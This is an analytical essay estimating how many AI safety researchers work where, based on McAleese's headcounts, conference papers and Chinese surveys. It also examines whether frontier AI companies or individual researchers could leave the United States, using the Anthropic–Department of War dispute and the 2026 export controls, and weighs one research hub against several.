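*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research (604 people at 67 active organisations) and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn and publications and made an "intuitive guess" at how many people each had working on safety. By Zeki's count, the United States alone has about 220,000 AI authors and inventors.

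McAleese estimated that technical staff were growing by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. The first rate is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. For example, his data show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, when it can't have had nearly that many. But the apparent doubling since 2022 is partly because he found organisations he had missed before. One reader noticed that his figures for past years had risen with the update and suggested that the true current total might also be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese thought this was a good observation, but he attributed some of the revision to his new assumption about past sizes.

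A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not people working on AI safety. Many university researchers do such work without calling it that. The same researcher said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed with the first point. However, some of his figures may be too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he listed there worked on the most relevant topics. Readers also found that he had listed Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers, twice, with 10 people and with 40. The table now gives it 30.

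### Countries and employers

The table below counts each active technical organisation on McAleese's list entirely under the country of its head office, and each university group under the country of the university he names.

| Head office | Frontier AI companies | Universities | Government | Other nonprofits and companies | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 106 | 0 | 196 | 362 | 60% |
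| United Kingdom | 30 | 15 | 51 | 47 | 143 | 24% |
| Canada, China, Czech Republic, Switzerland | 0 | 15 | 0 | 18 | 33 | 5% |
| No clear head office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 66 | 11% |
| Total | 90 | 136 | 51 | 327 | 604 | 100% |

Canada, China and the Czech Republic have ten people each. Eleven organisations, including Apart Research, have no clear head office, mostly because they are small or work remotely. If all eleven were American, the US share would be 71%.

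The rule puts all of Google DeepMind's safety staff in Britain, although some work in California, and all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the United States, although both have offices in London. It also puts David Krueger's group of 15 in Britain, because McAleese lists it under Cambridge. Krueger had already moved to Montreal, and counting his group there would raise Canada's share from 2% to 4%.

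Five employers account for 30% of the total: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier AI companies employ only 15% of the people McAleese counted, which is probably an underestimate. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and McAleese left out company staff who work on safety only part of the time.

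Britain's AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's figure. Counting 100 people there and 40 at DeepMind would raise Britain's share to 31% and lower America's to 55%. But this updates only two British entries, and American employers have presumably grown too.

Policy work is more widely spread. The largest policy employer on McAleese's list is the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, with 50 people. Four Chinese organisations employ 35 of the 489 policy staff he lists individually, or 7%.

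### What papers add

A count of papers captures researchers whom McAleese missed. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted at three leading AI conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 as AI safety research. The share of accepted papers classified this way rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only about 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The proportion with such a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026.

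The number of safety papers doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, while McAleese estimates that staff grew far more slowly. Most of the new authors therefore seem to come from outside the dedicated organisations, which supports the complaint that he undercounted universities. Some of them may have written only one safety paper between other projects, so not all of them should be added to his count of the workforce.

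How much of this research comes from companies depends on how one credits a paper. Suppose a university leads a paper written by five of its researchers and one Google DeepMind employee. DeepMind gets credit only if the count includes every author's employer, rather than just the institution that led the work.

| Organisation | Papers it led | Papers with any of its staff as authors |
|---|---|---|
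| MATS | 48 | – |
| Mila | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

The method favours MATS, a Berkeley programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Papers count towards MATS even if they mention the programme only in their acknowledgements, and some papers count towards Mila when its members only co-wrote or supervised them. DeepMind staff contributed to more than twice as many papers as they led, so the companies' influence extends well beyond their own teams. Even so, DeepMind's name is on fewer than one in twenty safety papers.

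Conference papers leave out a lot of safety research, though, because many researchers publish in blog posts and company reports or not at all. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to, but McAleese counted ten people working on control at one Berkeley nonprofit, Redwood Research. Funding for the papers was more concentrated than employment. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers, and no other philanthropic funder in more than ten.

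*The state of global AI safety research* gives each country's share of safety-related articles. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, and covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, so its figures mostly predate the boom that followed ChatGPT.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of dedicated technical organisations, 2025 | 60% | 2% |
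| Safety-related articles, 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% |
| Most-cited tenth of those articles | 58% | 20% |

European authors wrote 19% of the articles and 15% of the most-cited ones. ETO defined safety broadly, to include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and ways of explaining a model's decisions. Many researchers who study these topics would not consider themselves part of the field McAleese was counting. ETO also left out articles without an English title or abstract, so it may have underestimated China's share.

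If a crisis forced the Bay Area's employers to close, the number of safety papers worldwide might fall only modestly, because most authors work elsewhere. But the field would lose many of its full-time specialists and much of its access to unreleased models.

### The Bay Area and London

Organisations based in the Bay Area employ about 270 of the 604 people on McAleese's list, or 45%. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. METR, Redwood Research, MATS and several university groups are across the bay in Berkeley, so a researcher can change employers without moving house. This concentration may attract newcomers, but it also means that California law and US visa rules apply to nearly half the field.

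London-based organisations employ about 120 of Britain's 143 researchers. They include the AI Security Institute, DeepMind and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Oxford has become less important for technical work since the university's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the field's first research centres, closed in 2024. GovAI also began in Oxford. McAleese lists it as Britain's largest policy group, with 40 people.

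The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It receives £66 million (about $88 million) a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will get about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). McAleese lists the American centre's ten people under policy work, so the table of employers shows no technical staff for the US government.

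The British institute in London has one of the world's largest AI safety teams, but much of what it studies belongs to companies in California. Its money and specialists have helped it get access to American models. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. But companies do not tell the institute how they train their leading models, and it has no power to regulate them.

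Frontier AI companies also have offices in other countries, but an office may do mostly sales or lobbying. A list of company addresses would make safety research look more widely spread than it is.

### Montreal, Singapore and other governments

Montreal's only organisation on McAleese's technical list is LawZero, a ten-person nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched in 2025. Mila's 46 papers suggest that far more safety research happens in Montreal than the list shows. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, belongs to LawZero, Mila and the Université de Montréal (Bengio, 2026). Universities employ many of the city's researchers, so a count of safety organisations misses most of them.

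Singapore has no organisation on the technical list, but its government has a safety institute, hosted by Nanyang Technological University. Australia, Canada, France, India and Japan have also set up institutes, according to The New York Times. Their work varies, and an institute that mainly coordinates university projects may employ few researchers. In May and June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced closer cooperation with its Australian counterpart and with the German government.

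### Beijing and Shanghai

The only Chinese technical group on McAleese's list is Yaodong Yang's ten-person group at Peking University. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found many more. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key research groups and nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. The 2026 edition counted 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and 57 papers in April, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A single month is a rough guide because researchers often rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, but the growth is clearly large.

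If each of the 28 groups had the equivalent of five full-time safety researchers, China would have 140, and its share of McAleese's corrected total would be 19% instead of 2%. Five is a guess, and the counts for other countries' universities would also need correcting. Still, the calculation shows that the 2% depends mainly on which groups McAleese found. By one ranking, more elite AI researchers of all kinds now work in China than in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

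Beijing has Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Beijing AI Safety Institute and CAICT, a government research academy that works on technology policy and standards. The main employer in Shanghai is the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which co-wrote about a tenth of the papers Concordia AI counted. The lab runs a widely used platform for testing models, although, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, safety is not its stated focus. China's closest equivalent to Britain's institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched in early 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). It is a network of existing institutions, so counting staff at both the association and its members would count many people twice.

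China has very few independent nonprofits like METR or Redwood Research. Nick Corvino argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that scarce donations and the rules on charities push researchers towards established institutions. To fund work in China, foreign nonprofits must register an office there or work through a Chinese partner. Money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account.

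Chinese companies have only recently begun to set up separate safety departments. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, created an alignment and preparedness team in its AI research unit and began looking for ten researchers worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that a Chinese news site described it as the first such department at a leading AI developer in China. The team will have hubs in China and the United States, according to Tech Times' *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026). Under the head-office rule, researchers at the US hub would count as Chinese.

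### Where the researchers come from

McAleese didn't record nationality or visa status, and counts of papers generally go by where authors work. A Chinese citizen at Berkeley counts as American in both, so it is uncertain how many safety researchers a change in visa rules would affect.

The best substitute is data on AI researchers in general. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 31% of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. If safety staff were similar, about 250 of the 362 people at American organisations would have taken their first degree abroad. That number could be badly wrong, because safety organisations often recruit through their own training programmes and may attract a different mix of people. We also wouldn't know how many need a visa, since some who came as students have become citizens or permanent residents.

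Americans also move abroad to work on AI safety. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist, joined the AI Security Institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads the team that tries to break through AI models' safeguards. Apart from senior leaders, staff there earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some safety researchers will evidently accept much lower pay for work they consider important, but the institute employs only those who did, so it's unclear how many others would.

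China attracts far fewer foreign AI researchers than the United States. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but ByteDance may still find it easier to hire Chinese researchers who are already abroad than to persuade foreigners to move to Beijing.

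## Could safety researchers, or the companies that employ them, leave?

Most AI safety researchers in the United States could move abroad, but the frontier AI companies probably couldn't. A researcher can resign and take her knowledge with her, while a company would also have to move its chips, money and models, and the US government has legal powers it could use to stop all three. AI companies had hinted that they might relocate to avoid regulation, but in February 2026 the government gave one of them a much stronger reason to consider it.

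### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

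On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. When the deadline came, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior official at the department wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to its chief executive about the contract.

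Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished it for criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

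Lin's ruling and the designation she had not considered both remained in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, while the request was still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

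Soon after Hegseth's announcement, some Europeans suggested that Anthropic might simply move to Europe. Leicht replied in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that they were treating Anthropic as a software company, a group of clever engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco.

### Woodruff's argument

Anders Woodruff made the fullest case that such a move would fail, in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. His argument has six steps:

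1. To escape American control, a company must take its chips, staff, money and models. Anything it leaves behind gives the government a hold over it.
2. The president can block the chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Moving your own chips to another country counts as exporting them, even if nobody buys them.
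3. The president can block transfers of money and models under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This covers transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither power needs a vote in Congress, and people who break either law can go to prison.
4. The company couldn't leave secretly. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, and a frontier company would have to move millions.
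5. If it left without these assets, it would fall behind its rivals.
6. Officials, Congress and the public would want to stop it.

Woodruff concludes that the companies will stay and that their threats to leave are empty. He also thinks a president could much more easily stop a company from leaving the United States than nationalise it, since seizing private property needs the consent of Congress.

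### Would the legal powers work?

The government's power over chips is the firmest, because it already restricts their export. IEEPA has more gaps, since it does not let the president restrict personal communications, ordinary travel or most "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on some of these exceptions when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are informational materials. Woodruff thinks a recent ruling against Trump's tariffs has little bearing here, because tariffs are taxes and not outright restrictions.

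Readers raised two further objections when *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One was that export controls don't seem to cover model weights. The other was that a company needn't own data centres, so it could move to Europe and keep renting American ones.

An episode in June 2026 weakens both objections. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Officials believed somebody had found a way around the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

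The order was on weak legal ground. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. A government that can cut off a model in an evening can presumably also cut off a foreign company's use of American data centres, at least until a judge intervenes.

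Judges may not intervene quickly. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, and it took more than six months to rule. In refusing, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Courts would probably be just as reluctant to step in for a company that tried to leave during a crisis. Even if the company won, its rivals would have had months to get ahead.

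### What would a company lose by going?

By Leicht's figures, Amazon was building a site for Anthropic with around a million of its Trainium2 chips, while the European Union's public supercomputers together had about 57,000 AI chips. The comparison leaves out private data centres in Europe and differences between chips, but the gap is more than seventeen to one, so it would still be large even if the comparison were far off. The EU's planned "gigafactories" for AI would not open before 2028. A company that left would also have trouble buying new chips, because the US government can threaten to cut off manufacturers that rely on American equipment and software.

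Money would be nearly as hard to replace. One LessWrong reader cited Crunchbase figures showing that venture capital investment in 2025 was $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Leicht expected that moving would delay the sale and let OpenAI go public first.

A company can survive losing its position, as the part of Yandex that left Russia did, though it had the government's approval and kept valuable assets. An AI company that abandoned its American assets could still do useful safety research on other people's models, but it would no longer decide how to train the most capable ones. Some safety researchers work at AI companies because those companies make that decision.

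### Would the government try to stop it?

The best evidence that the US government would stop an AI company from leaving is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. An administration willing to force a company to supply its model would be very unlikely to let the company move that model to Canada. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House's main statement of AI policy, also called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative".

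But the same administration has let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell some of them to China. Woodruff accepted on LessWrong that this was weak evidence against his argument. He thinks the cases differ because Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in America, and because the government can stop chip sales later but can't easily bring back a company. That seems right, but a president could still care more about a particular deal than about the principle. This administration denounced Anthropic in February, and by April it was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

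### Slow moves and moves to an ally

A company could avoid an open break by expanding abroad gradually, an approach Leicht favours. He advises allied governments to offer contracts, capital and quick permits for data centres, and to present the arrangement to Washington as investment in American firms. Woodruff expects a backlash even against gradual moves, and cites a Biden administration rule, since rescinded, that would have required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

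Leicht is probably right that slow growth abroad is possible, as frontier companies already have foreign offices and nobody has stopped them. But an American company's London office is still subject to American law. The June order covered foreigners "inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A British researcher would have needed a licence in London as well as in San Francisco. Foreign offices would protect a company only if they could operate without the parent, with their own chips, models and bank accounts, and the US government would be most likely to object if they became that independent.

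Moving to an ally wouldn't remove American pressure either. The United States has forced European companies to comply with its sanctions on Iran and has pressed allies to restrict chip sales to China. Woodruff suggests the United States could limit the diplomatic damage of acting against a company that moved by prosecuting only its leaders and denying the company American cloud services. Some LessWrong readers doubted that any country was both rich enough to host a frontier company and independent enough to protect it. Canada, the obvious candidate, depends heavily on trade with the United States.

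Woodruff's case against a sudden departure is therefore strong. Even if courts rejected some of the powers he describes, the government would need only one effective obstacle to stop a company from leaving. His case against gradual expansion is weaker, but such expansion wouldn't give a company much independence.

### What holds individual researchers?

None of this stops a person from leaving, and Woodruff agrees that staff can probably move abroad, even to work for a foreign competitor. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French company Mistral, which continues to hire from American companies without objection from the US government. Researchers stay mostly because of their connection to an employer.

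An H-1B visa lets a foreigner work for the employer that sponsored it. If the job ends, the holder usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, get a different immigration status or leave. The visa therefore discourages people from resigning but does nothing to keep them in the country, and it forces some of them out if their employer collapses. Leaving is also harder to reverse, because someone who gives up the job may need a new sponsor to return, and that sponsor may have to pay the large fee the administration has been trying to impose. People partway through the long wait for permanent residence have another reason to stay.

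AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees typically earn over four years. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares on these terms and resigns after 18 months. She keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million. Even the shares she keeps may be hard to sell while the company is private. A stock market listing would make them easier to sell and might make it easier for researchers to leave, just as rising land prices helped Shanghai's firms pay for a new start in Hong Kong.

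**Non-compete clauses** stop people from joining a rival for some time after they leave. They are void in California. British courts enforce them if they are no broader than is reasonable to protect the employer's business, so a researcher who leaves DeepMind in London for a competitor may have to wait months. A university or a nonprofit is less likely to count as a competitor. In both places, departing staff must still keep trade secrets and leave the company's code and models behind.

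A security clearance doesn't usually prevent its holder from emigrating, but the duty to protect secrets continues after the job ends. Another country may not accept the clearance, in which case the holder has to be vetted again before doing similar work there. Most safety research needs no clearance, so this mainly affects people who test models for governments or work on military uses.

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). This rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. Published research is outside the regulations, so a researcher can teach a published method anywhere. Unpublished methods are riskier to take abroad because they may be both controlled technology and trade secrets.

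Such controls can also push people out. For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use its best models. On 26 June the government exempted them for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born. A ban on foreign nationals would shut out a smaller share, because many of these staff are now citizens or permanent residents, so the paper overstates the effect when it says that such a ban shuts out most of the companies' engineers. A lasting order of this kind would still make some people's jobs impossible and give them good reason to look for work in another country.

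The easiest way to emigrate is often to transfer to the employer's foreign office, which was also a common route out of Israel. A researcher who transfers keeps her salary, continues to earn her shares and doesn't trigger her non-compete, but she still depends on an American company.

### Which safety work could move?

A researcher who can leave may still be unable to continue the same research. Safety work divides roughly by what it needs.

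| What the work needs | Examples | Could it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and internal data | Testing a model before release, changing how a company trains it, monitoring AI agents inside the company | Only if the company gives access and the US government allows it |
| Public or open-weight models and modest compute | Much of interpretability, experiments on controlling AI systems, tests of released models | Yes, with some money for computing |
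| People and texts | Governance, law, forecasting, mathematical theory | Yes, but advisers may lose influence |

Frontier AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, which also tests some models before release, employed 28% of the technical staff McAleese counted. Not all of these staff need access to unreleased models, and some people elsewhere do, but the figure suggests that most of the field could in principle work from another country. The 28% would be much harder to replace, because nobody outside a company can check its claims about a model without access to it.

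The British institute shows that such work can take place abroad. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. But its access depends on the goodwill of American companies and, since June, on the Commerce Department. The June order made no general exception for allied governments.

Open-weight models are safer to rely on. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run them, and no government can recall a copy that researchers have already downloaded. A small team could also afford the computing. Renting eight advanced chips for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000, probably less than the salaries of two or three researchers. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leading American ones. That hardly matters for many questions about how models work, but it matters a lot for studying abilities that only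 the newest models have, or for finding out whether a particular company's model is safe to release.

Work that needs only people and texts is the easiest to move. A mathematician who studies how an ideal agent would reason can work as well in Toronto as in Berkeley. A specialist in American AI law can also write from Toronto, but congressional staff are less likely to ask her to explain a bill. Much governance research depends on such contacts, so researchers who move may write the same papers but have less influence.

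### Does the work follow the compute?

In German science, people were much harder to replace than buildings. Automation could reverse this in AI research if models do more of the work and stay behind when researchers leave. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all its AI research, not just safety.

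Suppose AI leads a share *a* of a team's work. The whole team then emigrates, and the best tools it can get abroad lead a share *b*. If people lead as much work as before, the team's output, as a fraction of what it was, is

(1 − a) / (1 − b).

If AI leads 26% of the work at home (*a*) and 1% abroad (*b*), a team that leaves keeps about 75% of its output. If those shares rise to 80% and 50%, the team keeps 40%. Leaving therefore reduces the team's output more as automation advances, even though the tools available abroad are much better than before.

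The first pair of figures matches Anthropic's own in August and February, so it gives a rough idea of how much a team could lose by being six months behind. The real loss may be smaller, because some of the increase could have come from staff learning to delegate, a skill they would take with them. People might also take over some of the work that AI had led. A team abroad that can still buy the latest Claude models would not be six months behind.

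A researcher in London can supervise an AI system in an American data centre about as easily as one in San Francisco can, if the company and its government allow it, so the work needn't move to wherever the chips are. Automation therefore makes emigrants depend more on access to models and less on where they live. Researchers who leave because of a quarrel with the US government have the most to lose, since it may then restrict their access.

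AI may also automate some parts of safety research more easily than others. An AI system can run thousands of experiments and check whether a safeguard fails, but it is harder to verify its judgements about which risks matter or whether another AI system deserves trust. As long as people have to make those judgements themselves, that part of the work can move with them.

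## Should AI safety research be spread over several countries?

Splitting a research team between two countries probably costs more than it saves. A small second base abroad is much cheaper and can be worth having, as long as someone sets it up before a crisis and keeps it open. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI alignment, faced a similar decision in 2020 and 2021, when it spent months looking for a new location and then stayed in Berkeley.

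### MIRI's search for a new home

In March 2020 the pandemic closed MIRI's office, and many of its researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside. They felt their work went faster there, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Staff were already considering a move out of the Bay Area because of its housing shortage, its culture, what they considered bad government, and "tail risks" (unlikely but disastrous events). One employee gave the examples of a nuclear attack and a sudden change in how acceptable Americans found violence. It also seemed a good time to move because many staff had already left Berkeley.

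In its search for a new site, MIRI first favoured the area around Toronto and rural New Hampshire, within a couple of hours' drive of Boston. By spring 2021, after hundreds of hours of research, it favoured Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington state near the Canadian border, and Peekskill, a town of 24,000 a little over an hour by train from New York City. Each had a property for sale that MIRI could turn into a campus. Fear of American politics was one reason for the search, but neither town would have protected MIRI from a national crisis.

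An employee of Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, objected that both towns were too far from a big city. The employee argued that MIRI would have trouble hiring good researchers there because they often have partners who also need jobs. The employee was giving a personal opinion and wanted MIRI to succeed.

The MIRI employee mingyuan, also writing in a personal capacity, had raised a related problem in autumn 2020. MIRI belonged to a community of "rationalists", people who had mostly met through the forum LessWrong and shared an interest in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. Mingyuan estimated that at least 400 of them lived in the Bay Area. There were about 38 shared houses, and mingyuan assumed that each held five people, or 190 in total, and that this was half the community. The resulting figure of 380 was probably too low, because nearly 300 tickets had sold for a single winter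 celebration. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire.

This was a guess about friends, not a survey, and most of the 400 were not AI researchers. It still shows how much an organisation might leave behind by moving alone. Mingyuan advised staying in the Bay Area, going to Boston if California became too difficult, and going to Oxford if leaving the United States became necessary. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute and a settled group of researchers, and was an hour by train from London. But the institute closed in 2024, so Oxford lost much of its value as a refuge within four years, without any crisis in America.

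In summer 2021 MIRI decided to stay, mainly because it had largely given up on the research programme it began in 2017 and did not know what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years. It therefore did not want to take on the large cost of moving right away. It had also become more doubtful about its favourite places. Instead of moving, it let more of its staff work from elsewhere.

### How would anyone know when to leave?

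Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, moved from China to the United States as a child. In 2020 he described how both sides of his family had failed to leave China before the Communists closed its borders.

One side of Dai's family owned a factory. They thought about leaving before the Communists won, but stayed after senior party members assured them that they would be treated well. The new government took most of their property, and they ended up in one room of their old house, which they shared with about four other families. On the other side, Dai's grandmother wanted to leave and had obtained visas, but his grandfather, a physicist, believed in the revolution. The family could still have left for about a year after the Communist victory, but during that year the grandfather held an important post and gave speeches around the country, and his wife's worries seemed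 mistaken. He later spent ten years in a makeshift prison during the Cultural Revolution and died soon after his release.

Dai's grandparents therefore had the most encouraging news just when leaving was easiest. Someone who waits for clear proof of danger could easily make the same mistake and stay too long.

In June 2020, during the protests and riots that followed the police killing of George Floyd, users of LessWrong discussed what would make them leave the United States. One named concentration camps and an end to freedom of assembly. Another would go to Canada or Mexico "on vacation" if Donald Trump refused to leave office, and decide what to do next from there. Some kept cryptocurrency to pay for flights in case the government froze their bank accounts. Most expected at least several weeks' warning. Ukrainian men had no warning in 2022. One user pointed out that getting into another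 country might be harder than getting out of the United States.

Others thought the preparations excessive. In *How much rioting is actually going on in the US right now?*, a discussion from the same month, one user described how rich Chinese families acquire a second citizenship, but thought Americans were very unlikely to need one. Mingyuan considered widespread political violence incredibly unlikely and thought a car and a passport were enough preparation. A third view was that anyone who expected the country to collapse within ten years should leave at once, because nobody can reliably predict the last safe month to leave. The calculation of when to leave suggests that this is right only if leaving is likely enough to become impossible before the danger passes.

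In the same discussion, one user wanted to protect his family in case AI risk became a political issue. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding*, an anonymous post written after Trump returned to office, predicted that AI magnates might use the state to weaken campaigns for AI safety. In 2026 the government did apply pressure over AI safeguards, but to an AI company, Anthropic, rather than to the campaigners the post had expected.

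A few people have already acted on such worries. Fortune (2025) describes an OpenAI employee named Habryn, who left San Francisco for Sweden with her wife and six-year-old daughter because of the direction of American politics. She gave up a job she loved and a city that felt like home. An organisation can't rely on its staff to move together. If 20 people each decide for themselves when and where to go, they will leave at different times for different countries, and the team will break up even though everyone is safe.

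### The case for one hub

Recruiting is easier in a large hub. A programmer who moves to the Bay Area for a job in AI safety can find another if the first goes badly, and a partner who works in technology can find work there too. Newcomers meet experienced researchers at parties and in shared offices as well as at conferences. Researchers also live near the staff of frontier AI companies, whose decisions they hope to influence. Washington and London offer similar access to governments.

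These benefits probably depend on experience. In Nazi Germany, losing good colleagues harmed doctoral students but not established scientists. If AI safety is similar, an experienced researcher could leave the Bay Area without much harm to her own work, but a beginner who never lived there would lose more. MIRI's experience in the countryside fits this, since its researchers thought they worked faster there, away from the wider community but seeing more of each other. However, they were judging their own productivity, and one thing they found by working faster was that their main project was failing.

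A big hub also weakens smaller ones. The organisers of a local group are often the people who most want to work in the field, so they move to where the jobs are, and the group shrinks or closes. Participants in *One hub or many*, a LessWrong discussion, disagreed about whether this matters. One argued that a single hub is best for building one organisation as fast as possible, while several hubs are better for spreading ideas and finding new ones.

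New hubs are also hard to start, because few people will move to a city without employers in the field, and few employers will open where there is nobody to hire. Anyone able to solve that problem could probably spend the time on other valuable work.

### The case for several

Many capable people can't move to California or London. Some can't get a visa. Others are in their forties, with a mortgage and children at school, and would change careers only if they didn't have to move. A hub in their own city could employ people who would otherwise never join the field. A shared office can be enough at first, because it gives remote workers colleagues and curious local engineers a place to visit.

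CalEA's *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* (August 2026) proposed a way to start such hubs quickly. Experienced founders would spend three to six months in a city, find a local person to run the hub, and keep advising it after they left. CalEA, who had started a hub in Lisbon, suggested Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta among other places, and aimed for at least four new hubs in a year. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI needs, yet a public map of AI safety communities showed none there. The map showed seven in all of Africa, fewer than in the Netherlands.

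One reader doubted that an outsider could replace local knowledge and contacts, and thought it would be simpler to give existing groups more advice. CalEA responded to the general worry by saying that outsiders had already helped start hubs in Singapore and Lisbon. These examples show that a founder from abroad can open a hub, but both hubs are too new to tell whether they will last or produce much research. CalEA also accepted that the best local leaders might leave for London or San Francisco.

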